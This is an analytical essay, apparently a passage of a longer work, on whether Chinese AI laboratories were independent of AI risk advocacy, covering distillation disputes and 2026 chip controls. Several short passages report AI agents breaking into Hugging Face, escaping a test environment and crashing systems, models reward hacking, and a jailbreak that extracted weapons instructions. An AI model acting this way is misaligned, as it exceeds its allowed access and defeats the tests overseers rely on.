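Chinese laboratories make a good control only if AI risk advocates had little influence on them. Amodei's year at Baidu shows there was some direct contact, and books, organisations and public statements could have spread the advocates' ideas further.

AI risk ideas include three things that people often lump together. The first is worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The second is the ambition to build AGI, which a reader can take from Bostrom even though he meant to alarm people. The third is practical safety work, such as testing whether a model will help someone make a weapon. The claim that advocates sped up AI depends mostly on the ambition, because worry and testing don't by themselves produce larger models.

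### Bostrom's readers in China

A Chinese edition of *Superintelligence* came out in 2015, the year after the original. That March, Bill Gates told Robin Li of Baidu in an interview that he would "highly recommend" the book, according to the book's Wikipedia article. So the head of the Chinese company most committed to deep learning had heard of Bostrom's argument nine months before OpenAI was founded. The argument had no visible effect on Baidu, which kept spending on search, speech and self-driving cars.

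Another book, *The Technological Singularity* by the London robotics professor Murray Shanahan, came out in Chinese about two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Yang (2016) reported in *Chinese edition of Technological Singularity comes at right time* that Shanahan called the book speculation about the future and rejected Ray Kurzweil's precise date of 2045 for machines overtaking people.

Chinese writers also took up the subject. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang wrote a long essay on the risks of superintelligence, which Ding translated in *The Bostrom of China?* while a graduate student at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom directed the institute, so in this case Chinese ideas reached the advocates' circle.

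Educated Chinese people could read books on AI risk years before ChatGPT, but there is no sign that anyone founded or funded a Chinese laboratory because of them. Founders may have read these books without mentioning them, so their silence proves little. The companies' spending is better evidence, and it went toward serving their existing customers.

### Why effective altruists held back

Effective altruists chose to do little outreach in China. In a 2018 guide, the effective altruist career advice group 80,000 Hours wrote that the movement needed many more people who knew China. But it also warned of the risks of building a broad movement there, as gpcn recalls in *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*.

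Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the group, opposed rushing to translate the movement's writings. He thought first impressions were hard to correct, and that in China a bad one might also bring censorship. A literal Chinese translation of "effective altruism" suggested great self-sacrifice and sounded like a foreign political ideology. One possible translation of "existential risk" was nearly the same as the name of a computer game. Todd preferred to talk privately with a few experts.

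A commenter in the forum thread *Question about contacting EAs in China* wrote that his caution had delayed most such translations for many years. The comment is sarcastic and may exaggerate. Some translations did appear, and gpcn credits the growing group of people working on China with supporting two of them: *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains how machines might escape human control, and *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival.

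The clearest organisational link is Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore. Its founder, Brian Tse, had spoken at effective altruist conferences before he started it. The group brings Chinese and foreign experts together and reports on Chinese safety research, but it doesn't train large models.

Money from the movement seems to have been even scarcer. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave OpenAI $30 million, and no comparable grant to a Chinese laboratory is on record. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, from autumn 2026, says independent safety work in China has "basically no money". People in San Francisco or London can earn a good living working on AI risk, but ChinaTalk describes it as "more of a hobby" in China. China has 539 billionaires by Forbes's count, but a 2016 law puts charities under the leadership of the Communist Party, and no Chinese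 equivalent of Open Philanthropy has appeared.

### What Chinese researchers worried about before 2023

Ding and Xiao checked whether the teams behind their 26 Chinese models had discussed ethics or governance. Ding and Xiao say in their summary that half had done so, and the exact count was 12. Three concerns came up most often:

- **Bias.** Inspur's engineers showed that Yuan 1.0 could produce sexist text if a user prompted it with opinions about traditional patriarchy.
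- **Misuse.** Alibaba's researchers wrote that they had tried to remove hate speech, terrorism and pornography from the training data of M6-10T, but that nobody could remove all of it.
- **Environmental harm.** Inspur, Baidu and Alibaba each presented faster training as a way to reduce emissions. They had reason to want faster training anyway, because it was cheaper.

Ding and Xiao advise against taking such passages at face value. Even at face value, the passages are about harms from existing models, and losing control of AI is not among the main concerns. A team at Renmin University in Beijing put artificial general intelligence in the title of its October 2021 paper on WenLan 2.0. Ding and Xiao describe the paper's discussion of harms as covering prejudice and fake news. So at least one Chinese group had adopted the goal of artificial general intelligence without any prominent worry about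 catastrophe.

Practical precautions were modest. In January 2023 the public could access four of the models or platforms, and only two of them, Yuan 1.0 and GLM-130B, required applicants to describe their background and purpose first.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces concern about AI catastrophe among a small group of Chinese scientists to the late 2010s. In 2021 China's science ministry published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control at all times. The binding rules that followed covered recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and politically sensitive text, which were more immediate concerns for the government.

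### From the extinction statement to Bletchley

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that Open Philanthropy had funded, published a one-sentence statement of the risk advocates' central claim, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several Chinese scientists signed it, including Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University. Zhang had been president of Baidu, a major Chinese AI laboratory, until 2019.

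That October, Chinese and Western scientists signed a joint letter in Oxford warning that uncontrolled development could pose unacceptable risks to humanity. The letter came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings. One of the main conveners was Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. In Shanghai in July 2024, Yao said that people had found a way to create a much more powerful "new species", and that without action "we are going to be eliminated".

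Yao also influences future founders through the undergraduate programme he runs, whose graduates end up at leading Chinese start-ups. But he gave these warnings after the main language model companies had started, so the warnings can't explain why those companies exist.

The British government invited China to its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Chinese safety research was growing at the same time. Concordia AI counted nearly 15 technical papers a month from Chinese groups on the safety of the most advanced models in the six months to May 2024. One of the papers, SALAD-Bench, tests whether a model will help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or with cyberattacks.

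### The companies' promises

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk and to say what they would do if a model crossed one. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign there. 01.AI and MiniMax signed nine months later, on the sidelines of the Paris summit.

Most Chinese companies made a domestic promise instead. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which a government think tank had announced. The companies promised to have testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, and to be open about what the models could and couldn't do.

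Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found some identical wording in the Seoul and Chinese promises and thought the Seoul ones had directly inspired the Chinese ones. The organisers of the Seoul summit had also approached Chinese companies beforehand. The Chinese promises therefore can't count as an independent case, which is Galton's problem again.

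The Chinese text gives more attention to protecting data and infrastructure and less to thresholds that a company must not cross, which were central in Seoul. It also adds a line on open-source models. Singer suggests that such thresholds looked too restrictive when the government wanted growth. DeepSeek formally accepted practical safety duties a month before it released R1, but did not clearly promise to stop at any particular point.

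Tests suggest that the promises changed little at first. In late 2025 a researcher at the China Media Project used a simple trick to get instructions for making drugs, explosives and biological weapons from DeepSeek-R1 and an Alibaba model. The trick had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier, but OpenAI had since blocked it. DeepSeek reported in its papers that such tricks succeeded up to three times as often on its model as on comparable ones from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. This figure is stronger evidence than the informal test, because DeepSeek had no reason to make itself look worse.

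### Who built China's safety institute

At Bletchley, Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, made its public debut at the Paris summit in February 2025.

Singer and colleagues based their account on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. They credit a few well-connected people, above all Yao, Zeng, Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the State Council. These people were already worried about severe risks, and they could point to the British and American institutes as a model. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute after Max Tegmark, an American physicist and prominent AI risk advocate, raised the subject. A month later the Communist Party's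 leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the Chinese institute, and the eventual association included several existing institutions so that the government didn't have to choose a winner.

The government probably supported it for different reasons. Singer and colleagues think officials mainly wanted a seat in international discussions. The association's features fit that view:

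- It had no visible staff or budget of its own, while the British institute started with £50 million a year.
- Its website was only in English.
- Its English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order.

People who helped build the association had reason to tell interviewers it was their own achievement, so the government may have played a larger part than the account suggests.

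One member, the Beijing Academy of AI, was already aiming at AGI when it built Wu Dao. By 2025 it also ran safety tests and helped represent China on catastrophic risk. Its ambition to build AGI therefore came before its public role in safety, whereas critics say that worry about AI came first at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What laboratories have said about severe risk

DeepSeek said almost nothing publicly about AI's dangers until November 2025, when its researcher Chen Deli spoke at a conference in Wuzhen. Gizmodo's *I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively* reported him saying that he was very positive about the technology but negative about its impact on society. His main concern was that AI would take people's jobs, and he thought technology companies should act as society's "defender".

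By autumn 2026 the subject of AI risk had become harder to avoid, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. A recent DeepSeek paper co-authored by Liang, quoted in the Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), calls the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy". This is a practical observation about software that acts on its own, and it doesn't show that Liang fears human extinction.

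Alibaba's Qwen team reached a related conclusion in June. It wrote that reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, is an inevitable result of training hard towards an imperfect goal. Safety researchers had warned of this for years. In 2016, Dario Amodei's team at OpenAI published a famous example, in which a program circled a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing a boat race. Chinese laboratories have since met the problem in their own models, so they don't need advocates to tell them about it.

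Chinese laboratories are less forthcoming about accidents. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reviewed their technical papers and found agents that misused network access and sometimes crashed internal systems. None of the papers described an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment. But in August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the limits of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to NDTV's *Explained*. Since 2025, China has required companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, so the published record probably understates what the laboratories know.

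The Chinese government's language has moved closest to that of the advocates. In September 2024 the regulator's safety framework said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, and the 2026 version describes AI as having a "self-accelerating trend". Advocates had been making these arguments since Yudkowsky's early writing. Tse told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but frame and rank them differently (*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*).

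Few in China have accepted that AI development should slow down. When Amodei called for pacing it in September 2026, China Daily described the American proposals as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. Kendra Schaefer, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argues in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes the risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Zeng, an exception, told the People's Daily in January that countries should slow the race to superintelligence.

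Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese models were advanced enough to have the risks that Americans were discussing. He said their makers might need to speed up to "feel the risks", though he also acknowledged the need for balance. This is the closest remark in the Chinese record to what critics accuse AI risk advocates of causing, because Xu used talk of danger as a reason to go faster. But it came far too late to explain why Chinese laboratories began scaling.

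### Where the ambition came from

Some people in China wanted to match human intelligence with AI before OpenAI existed, as the early hopes of Kai Yu and Liang show. An annual academic conference on AGI met in Beijing in the summer of 2013. But the conference had a link to the advocates, since Ben Goertzel, who helped start the series, had been research director at Yudkowsky's institute.

None of these people built a large language model before GPT-3. Building AGI became a common ambition among companies only after OpenAI had shown results. In 2017 Alibaba treated language processing as one research subject among many. In February 2025 its chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that AGI was the company's main goal. The Beijing Academy had named AGI as a goal earlier, but it opened in 2018, after AlphaGo and the national plan. At its 2021 conference it compared Wu Dao 2.0 with models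 from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

The companies thus probably got the idea that language models were the way to AGI mostly from OpenAI. DeepMind contributed by making AI a matter of national prestige. If advocates helped both laboratories get started, they indirectly influenced Chinese ambition, and that influence reached China years before any serious discussion of the danger. Critics can fairly call this the worst way for the advocates' ideas to spread.

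The influence has limits. Chinese companies may have wanted a product as popular as ChatGPT, whoever had made it. Their leaders also don't seem to share the American companies' expectation that AGI is close. Wu said in November 2025 that AI wouldn't surpass people for "a very long time". A month later, according to *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan* (Colville, 2026), Zhang, who had signed the extinction statement, said parity with humans was at least 20 years away. These are two public remarks, and executives in China have political reasons to sound calm. But the remarks suggest that Chinese companies can invest heavily in large models without believing what Amodei believed in 2020.

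### When China stops being a fair control

The advocates' direct influence on Chinese laboratories was slight until 2023. Their indirect influence, through DeepMind and OpenAI, began earlier, so the cut-off date depends on the question:

| Question | Fair control until | Event that ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Would large companies adopt deep learning for their products? | March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
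| Would a government make AI a national priority? | March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| Would anyone train a very large language model? | May 2020 | GPT-3 |
| Would companies and investors rush into chatbots? | November 2022 | ChatGPT |
| Would scientists and officials come to fear losing control of AI? | May 2023 | The extinction statement |

The dates are approximate. On a strict reading, the third could be fifteen months earlier, because OpenAI published GPT-2 in February 2019. The last is the least certain, because Chinese scientists could read Bostrom from 2015 and some were worried by the end of that decade. A Chinese result that came after any of these dates can still show independence if its timing rules out copying.

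The comparison is informative before May 2020 mainly because no Chinese laboratory is known to have started a model of GPT-3's size by then. That period is a fair test partly because AI risk advocates were cautious about China, which kept their organisations from building a large following there.

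## 2026: what happened when access to American models and chips narrowed

Chinese laboratories first borrowed from the West by reading papers and buying chips. In the 2020s they also began training models on the outputs of American models. They are accused of using Claude, among others. Claude is made by Anthropic, which has the closest ties to AI risk advocates of any large laboratory. If advocates sped up Anthropic, some of that speed-up could have reached China through Claude, regardless of what Chinese engineers thought about superintelligence.

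In the autumn of 2026, American companies and the American government made it harder for Chinese laboratories to use American models and chips. The laboratories' later progress is a rough test of how much they had relied on the United States.

### How distillation saves computing power

In these disputes, distilling a model means sending it a large number of questions, recording the answers and training another model to write similar ones. Strictly, distillation means training a model on the probabilities that a stronger model gives to each possible next token, but outsiders usually see only the finished text.

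Distillation saves the laboratory from paying experts to write good answers and from long trial and error to find which kinds of reasoning succeed, because the stronger model's owner has already done both. Answers that show their reasoning are the most useful, so some American companies hide their models' reasoning.

A laboratory can distil a model from a relatively small amount of the model's output. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 3,700 times as many.

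### Epoch AI's three ways to catch up

Epoch AI asked in an essay whether laboratories with a tenth of their rivals' compute could keep up. They could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or distil the leaders' models. Whichever they choose has to help them more than it helps the leaders, because a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both sides become twice as efficient.

**Inventing** is the only one of these that could put a poorer laboratory ahead. A chip shortage can push researchers towards risky ideas that save compute, while a rich laboratory loses more if its much larger training run fails. But laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments, so rich ones can test more ideas, and some inventions, including the transformer, save more compute in larger models. Rich laboratories also pay more. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared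 with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI therefore expected inventing to favour rich laboratories, and pointed out that OpenAI and Google had developed scaling laws and reasoning models. Baidu's 2017 study of scaling is only a partial exception, because Baidu was not poor.

Copying can be quick. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months from limited public information. But even a laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep advancing during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying hasn't freed them from doing research.

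Epoch AI thought **distilling** looked the most promising, but called the evidence patchy. When DeepSeek's researchers used R1's answers to train smaller Qwen models, the results depended heavily on the test. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3 percent on MATH, a set of school math problems, compared with R1's 97.3 percent. On GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, it scored 62.1 percent, compared with R1's 71.5 percent. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9 percent on MATH but only 33.8 percent on GPQA, where guessing would score about 25 percent.

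Epoch AI estimated that distillation matched the results of several times as much ordinary training compute on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. Broader tests suggested smaller savings. Olmo 3, an openly documented American model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's small models, which the company distils from its large ones, also do fairly well. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time.

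Epoch AI guessed that distillation could make a laboratory's compute go several times further, but not ten times. If it went four times further, for example, a tenfold disadvantage would become two and a half times. Epoch AI also listed reasons for doubt:

- Distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere, especially on questions that need a lot of stored knowledge.
- The leaders can keep their best models private or sell them only to chosen customers.
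- A model that reasons well in many settings usually needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning, which distillation can't fully replace.

It predicted that the gap between American and Chinese models would stay about the same or widen over the next two or three years, mainly because of chips.

### The accusations and the denials

By the time of that essay, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. Epoch AI thought MiniMax might have collected 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times the amount needed to distil R1.

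The dispute grew in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, then the strongest Chinese model on several tests. The Trump administration alleged that Moonshot had built it by distillation. Moonshot attributed the model to proprietary innovations, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*. China's government accused Washington of AI "hegemonism" and said that American companies had done similar things.

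In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation campaigns by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). OpenAI made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. Both claims appear in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a late-November Reuters report in The Business Times.

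Two hundred million exchanges could be a very large training set, totaling 200 billion tokens if each exchange averaged 1,000. But Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so ordinary Chinese programmers who use it also have to get around the restriction. Outsiders can't check how well Anthropic distinguished these programmers from people collecting training data. Anthropic also gains if governments believe that Chinese rivals depend on its work.

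Chinese researchers' own papers are better evidence that distillation is common. Reuters reviewed more than 80 academic papers and patents linked to China's military for the report that NDTV carried. In one paper, researchers from a military intelligence unit used GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive source code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. By November Reuters had reviewed more than 300 documents and found that Chinese organisations were using the outputs of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The researchers had no reason to invent these uses. But most of the military papers describe small, specialised systems, so they are weak evidence of how Moonshot or Alibaba train their best models.

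The accusation against Kimi K3 and the denial may both be partly true. Moonshot told China's National Business Daily that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, but a lab can make such changes and still use answers from another company's model in the last stages of training. An unnamed person told Reuters in November that Moonshot was distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. If that is right, Moonshot had been distilling for some time, but the claim comes from only one person.

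### Measuring the gap

The published estimates for 2026 range from near parity to most of a year:

| Measure | Date | Gap between the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, open and closed models | from January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| Stanford's AI Index | March 2026 | 2.7% |
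| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, older version | April 2026 | 54 against 60 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | after September 2026 | about 3% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, new version | November 2026 | 47 against 65 |

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number, had been American since 2023. Comparing open and closed models only roughly compares countries, because American companies publish some open models and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. But the best open models of early 2026 were mostly Chinese, including Z.AI's GLM-5, which *GLM-5 Scales Up* describes as more than twice the size of its predecessor.

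Caixin Global (2026) and others reported Stanford's figure. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, reported that Bloomberg's figure had fallen to about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. It also quotes Zhang Yaqin, the former Baidu president, as saying that the lag had shrunk from two or three years to two or three months.

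*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a later Tom's Hardware article, gave the November scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The article also cited Epoch AI's estimate of a six- to seven-month gap between Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and said the gap might reach nine months if the defences against distillation held. Britain's AI Security Institute has put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

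### Why the measures disagree

Percentages are the least informative of these figures because they depend on where a scale starts. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch index. That was 5 percent behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days later and scored 159.4. GPT-4 is only 21 percent behind GPT-5.5 Pro on the same scale, although it is more than three years older. A gap of 3 percent could therefore be a few weeks or several months of progress, depending on the test.

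A lag measured in months is easier to interpret, but its length depends on the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. Matching it to the next higher-scoring American model makes the lag look too short, and matching it to the next lower-scoring one makes the lag look too long. Instead, scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through each country's scores and compare the lines.

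Kimi K2.6's estimated lag behind American models depends on the method used. One method counts the time since an American model first beat its score, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had done five months earlier. The other divides the gap in points by the frontier's rate of progress, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year. On 20 April the best American model, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 6.1 points ahead, which also gives a lag of just over five months. Three days later GPT-5.5 Pro raised that to more than six and a half months, though nothing had changed in China. The second method also converts Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points between open and closed models into almost seven months, while Epoch AI's own estimate is four.

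Results also vary with the task. Kimi K3 came first in a ranking of front-end code, where people vote for the web page they prefer, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. On the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions, it scored about 39 percent, while some American models scored close to 90. An index that includes more tasks like front-end coding will show a smaller gap between Chinese and American models.

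The Artificial Analysis scores changed partly because the index changed. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put Kimi K2.6 at 54 in April. In November the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro got only 47, so the new version of the index must be harder. According to Artificial Analysis, the new version averages nine tests in four equally weighted categories, and one of the tests measures how often a model makes things up. Tom's Hardware says Chinese models lost a little ground on the added tests. Nobody can tell from the published totals how much of the gap's growth from 6 points to 18 came from those tests.

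The index has also given much smaller lags. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb used its scores to measure how long each leading open model came out after the first closed model with the same score. The gap was 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 3.4 months for Z.AI's GLM-5.2 in mid-2026. These gaps don't measure how much the leading closed models had improved in the meantime.

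All these measures cover only models that outsiders can test. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI now sells GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, only to approved customers. If American companies hold back more of their best models than Chinese companies do, the true gap is larger than the published one.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, argues that evaluations over the past year consistently showed China behind, even as talk of China catching up continued. The estimates of the gap in months support her argument. They are noisy, but almost all fall between two and ten months, and none shows a Chinese lead. Over the same period, the gap looked almost closed when measured in percentages.

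### The defences and the rule on rented chips

In October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. American companies also hide more of the reasoning their models write before answering, and DeepSeek was reportedly struggling with this.

The rule on chips followed in November. Export controls had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The Commerce Department had said its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm WilmerHale.

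The new rule took effect on 19 November. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out its main terms. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million points of computing performance, counted as in the 2022 rule. Linked data centres count together towards this limit, and access through intermediaries is included. The limit also applies if a data centre starts serving a Chinese company after its chips have arrived.

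The limit equals roughly 750 H100s, at about 16,000 points each. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, so renting a cluster like that abroad would now need a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with some exceptions for American companies.

Rented chips were a large part of China's supply. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that they could provide a quarter of the country's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a post on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had used Blackwell chips for their latest models. The United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell those chips to China.

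### Late models at Z.AI and Moonshot

The Reuters report in The Business Times relied on unnamed people familiar with the companies, two of whom said Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but hadn't. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released instead. One of the two blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, and said that Z.AI had hoped to finish by the end of the year but that the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

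Moonshot is more exposed to the rule because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 that July, about six months apart. A person with knowledge of the company said it expected the interval to stretch to 12 months or longer if it lost its foreign computing power entirely. That would put Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. The Information reported that Moonshot had already dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

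The headlines overstated how certain this was. Moonshot's 12-month figure is a worst-case forecast. Z.AI's delay had lasted a few weeks at most when Reuters reported it, and a model four times larger could easily have been late for ordinary engineering reasons. Both companies kept releasing smaller updates, which suggests only their largest training runs were affected.

### Confounders

The American measures overlapped, but the defences against distillation came first. Under the licensing rule, data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, so many of them can continue until mid-February 2027. A delay in November 2026 is therefore more likely to come from the defences than from the rule, which had been in force for little more than a week. But companies also act before they have to. Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers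 to the four South-East Asian countries, and Moonshot's cancelled deal may have been a response to the coming rule. By spring it will be very hard to separate the effects of the defences from those of the rule.

American progress also widened the gap. Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November, so two American companies had recently released models well ahead of any Chinese one. If American laboratories speed up while Chinese ones keep the same pace, the gap grows even if the restrictions have no effect.

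The sources have their own interests too. People at Chinese companies may prefer to blame Washington for a late model rather than their own planning. American companies that want tighter controls benefit from reports that the controls work.

Two companies are also a small sample. Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that China has dozens of capable developers and that one or two failures wouldn't remove it from the frontier. The useful test is how far behind the best Chinese model is in mid-2027, whichever company makes it, on an index that hasn't changed by then.

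AI risk advocacy may be one reason access narrowed. Dario Amodei wrote in his September essay on pacing that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", so that they have room to slow down. Qian reports that people in Washington gave her the same reason for stricter export controls and measures against distillation. Amodei's company, Anthropic, operates some of the defences against distillation. If these measures slow Chinese AI, people who worry about AI risk will have affected the control case again, this time by holding it back.

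### What a lasting slowdown would show

In the lag formula, blocking distillation lengthens the copying time (d) but has little direct effect on the independent date (I). If Chinese results come later once the defences tighten, while chips remain available, the earlier results probably came from copying. The near parity of mid-2026 would then have depended partly on American models, which would support the critics' view that anything that sped up American laboratories also sped up Chinese ones.

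Losing chips slows both copying and independent work, because a laboratory with entirely original ideas still needs chips to train its models. A slowdown that began only in spring 2027 would show that Chinese laboratories need foreign hardware, but it would be little evidence of where their ideas came from.

Either kind of slowdown could also exaggerate how much Chinese progress depended on American models. A laboratory that has relied on answers from American models and suddenly loses them is worse off than one that never had them and built up its own training data. By Liang Wenfeng's unconfirmed account, Chinese laboratories began building their own data in earnest only in late 2025. They might have started years earlier if they had never been able to copy from Claude and ChatGPT.

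The results also can't be used to infer what would have happened in 2020. Chinese laboratories copied GPT-3 by reading the paper and buying chips, not by training on the model's answers, so a slowdown now would not show whether they would have built such a model without the paper.

### What a recovery on Chinese chips would show

Moonshot has been trying to rent computing power in Europe and may have switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models. If Chinese laboratories keep up by such means, they will only have shifted their dependence from some American companies and data centres to others. They may not be able to rent in Europe for long, because the rule covers data centres worldwide.

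Recovery on Chinese chips would be better evidence of independence. Huawei's team trained PanGu-α on Chinese-designed chips in 2021, and DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's current chips. In June 2026 the food delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, and Gul says Meituan trained it without any Nvidia hardware. By the end of that month LongCat was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. That ranking measures popularity, and cheap models do well on it, so it doesn't show that LongCat was close to the frontier.

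The hardware gap is still wide. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chip can do about 2 petaFLOP/s at low precision. Nvidia's Rubin can do 35 to 50, so China would need roughly 17 to 25 Huawei chips to match its arithmetic, plus more electricity and faster connections between chips. Qian thinks China's abundant electricity helps it run less efficient chips but can't make up for the shortage of advanced chips and memory.

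If Chinese laboratories did recover this way without American outputs, they could evidently stay near the frontier after losing access to both American models and chips. That would matter to anyone who wants the West to slow down, because China could continue without Western models to learn from. It would be weaker evidence about the past, since the engineers would still be building on GPT-3, ChatGPT and o1.
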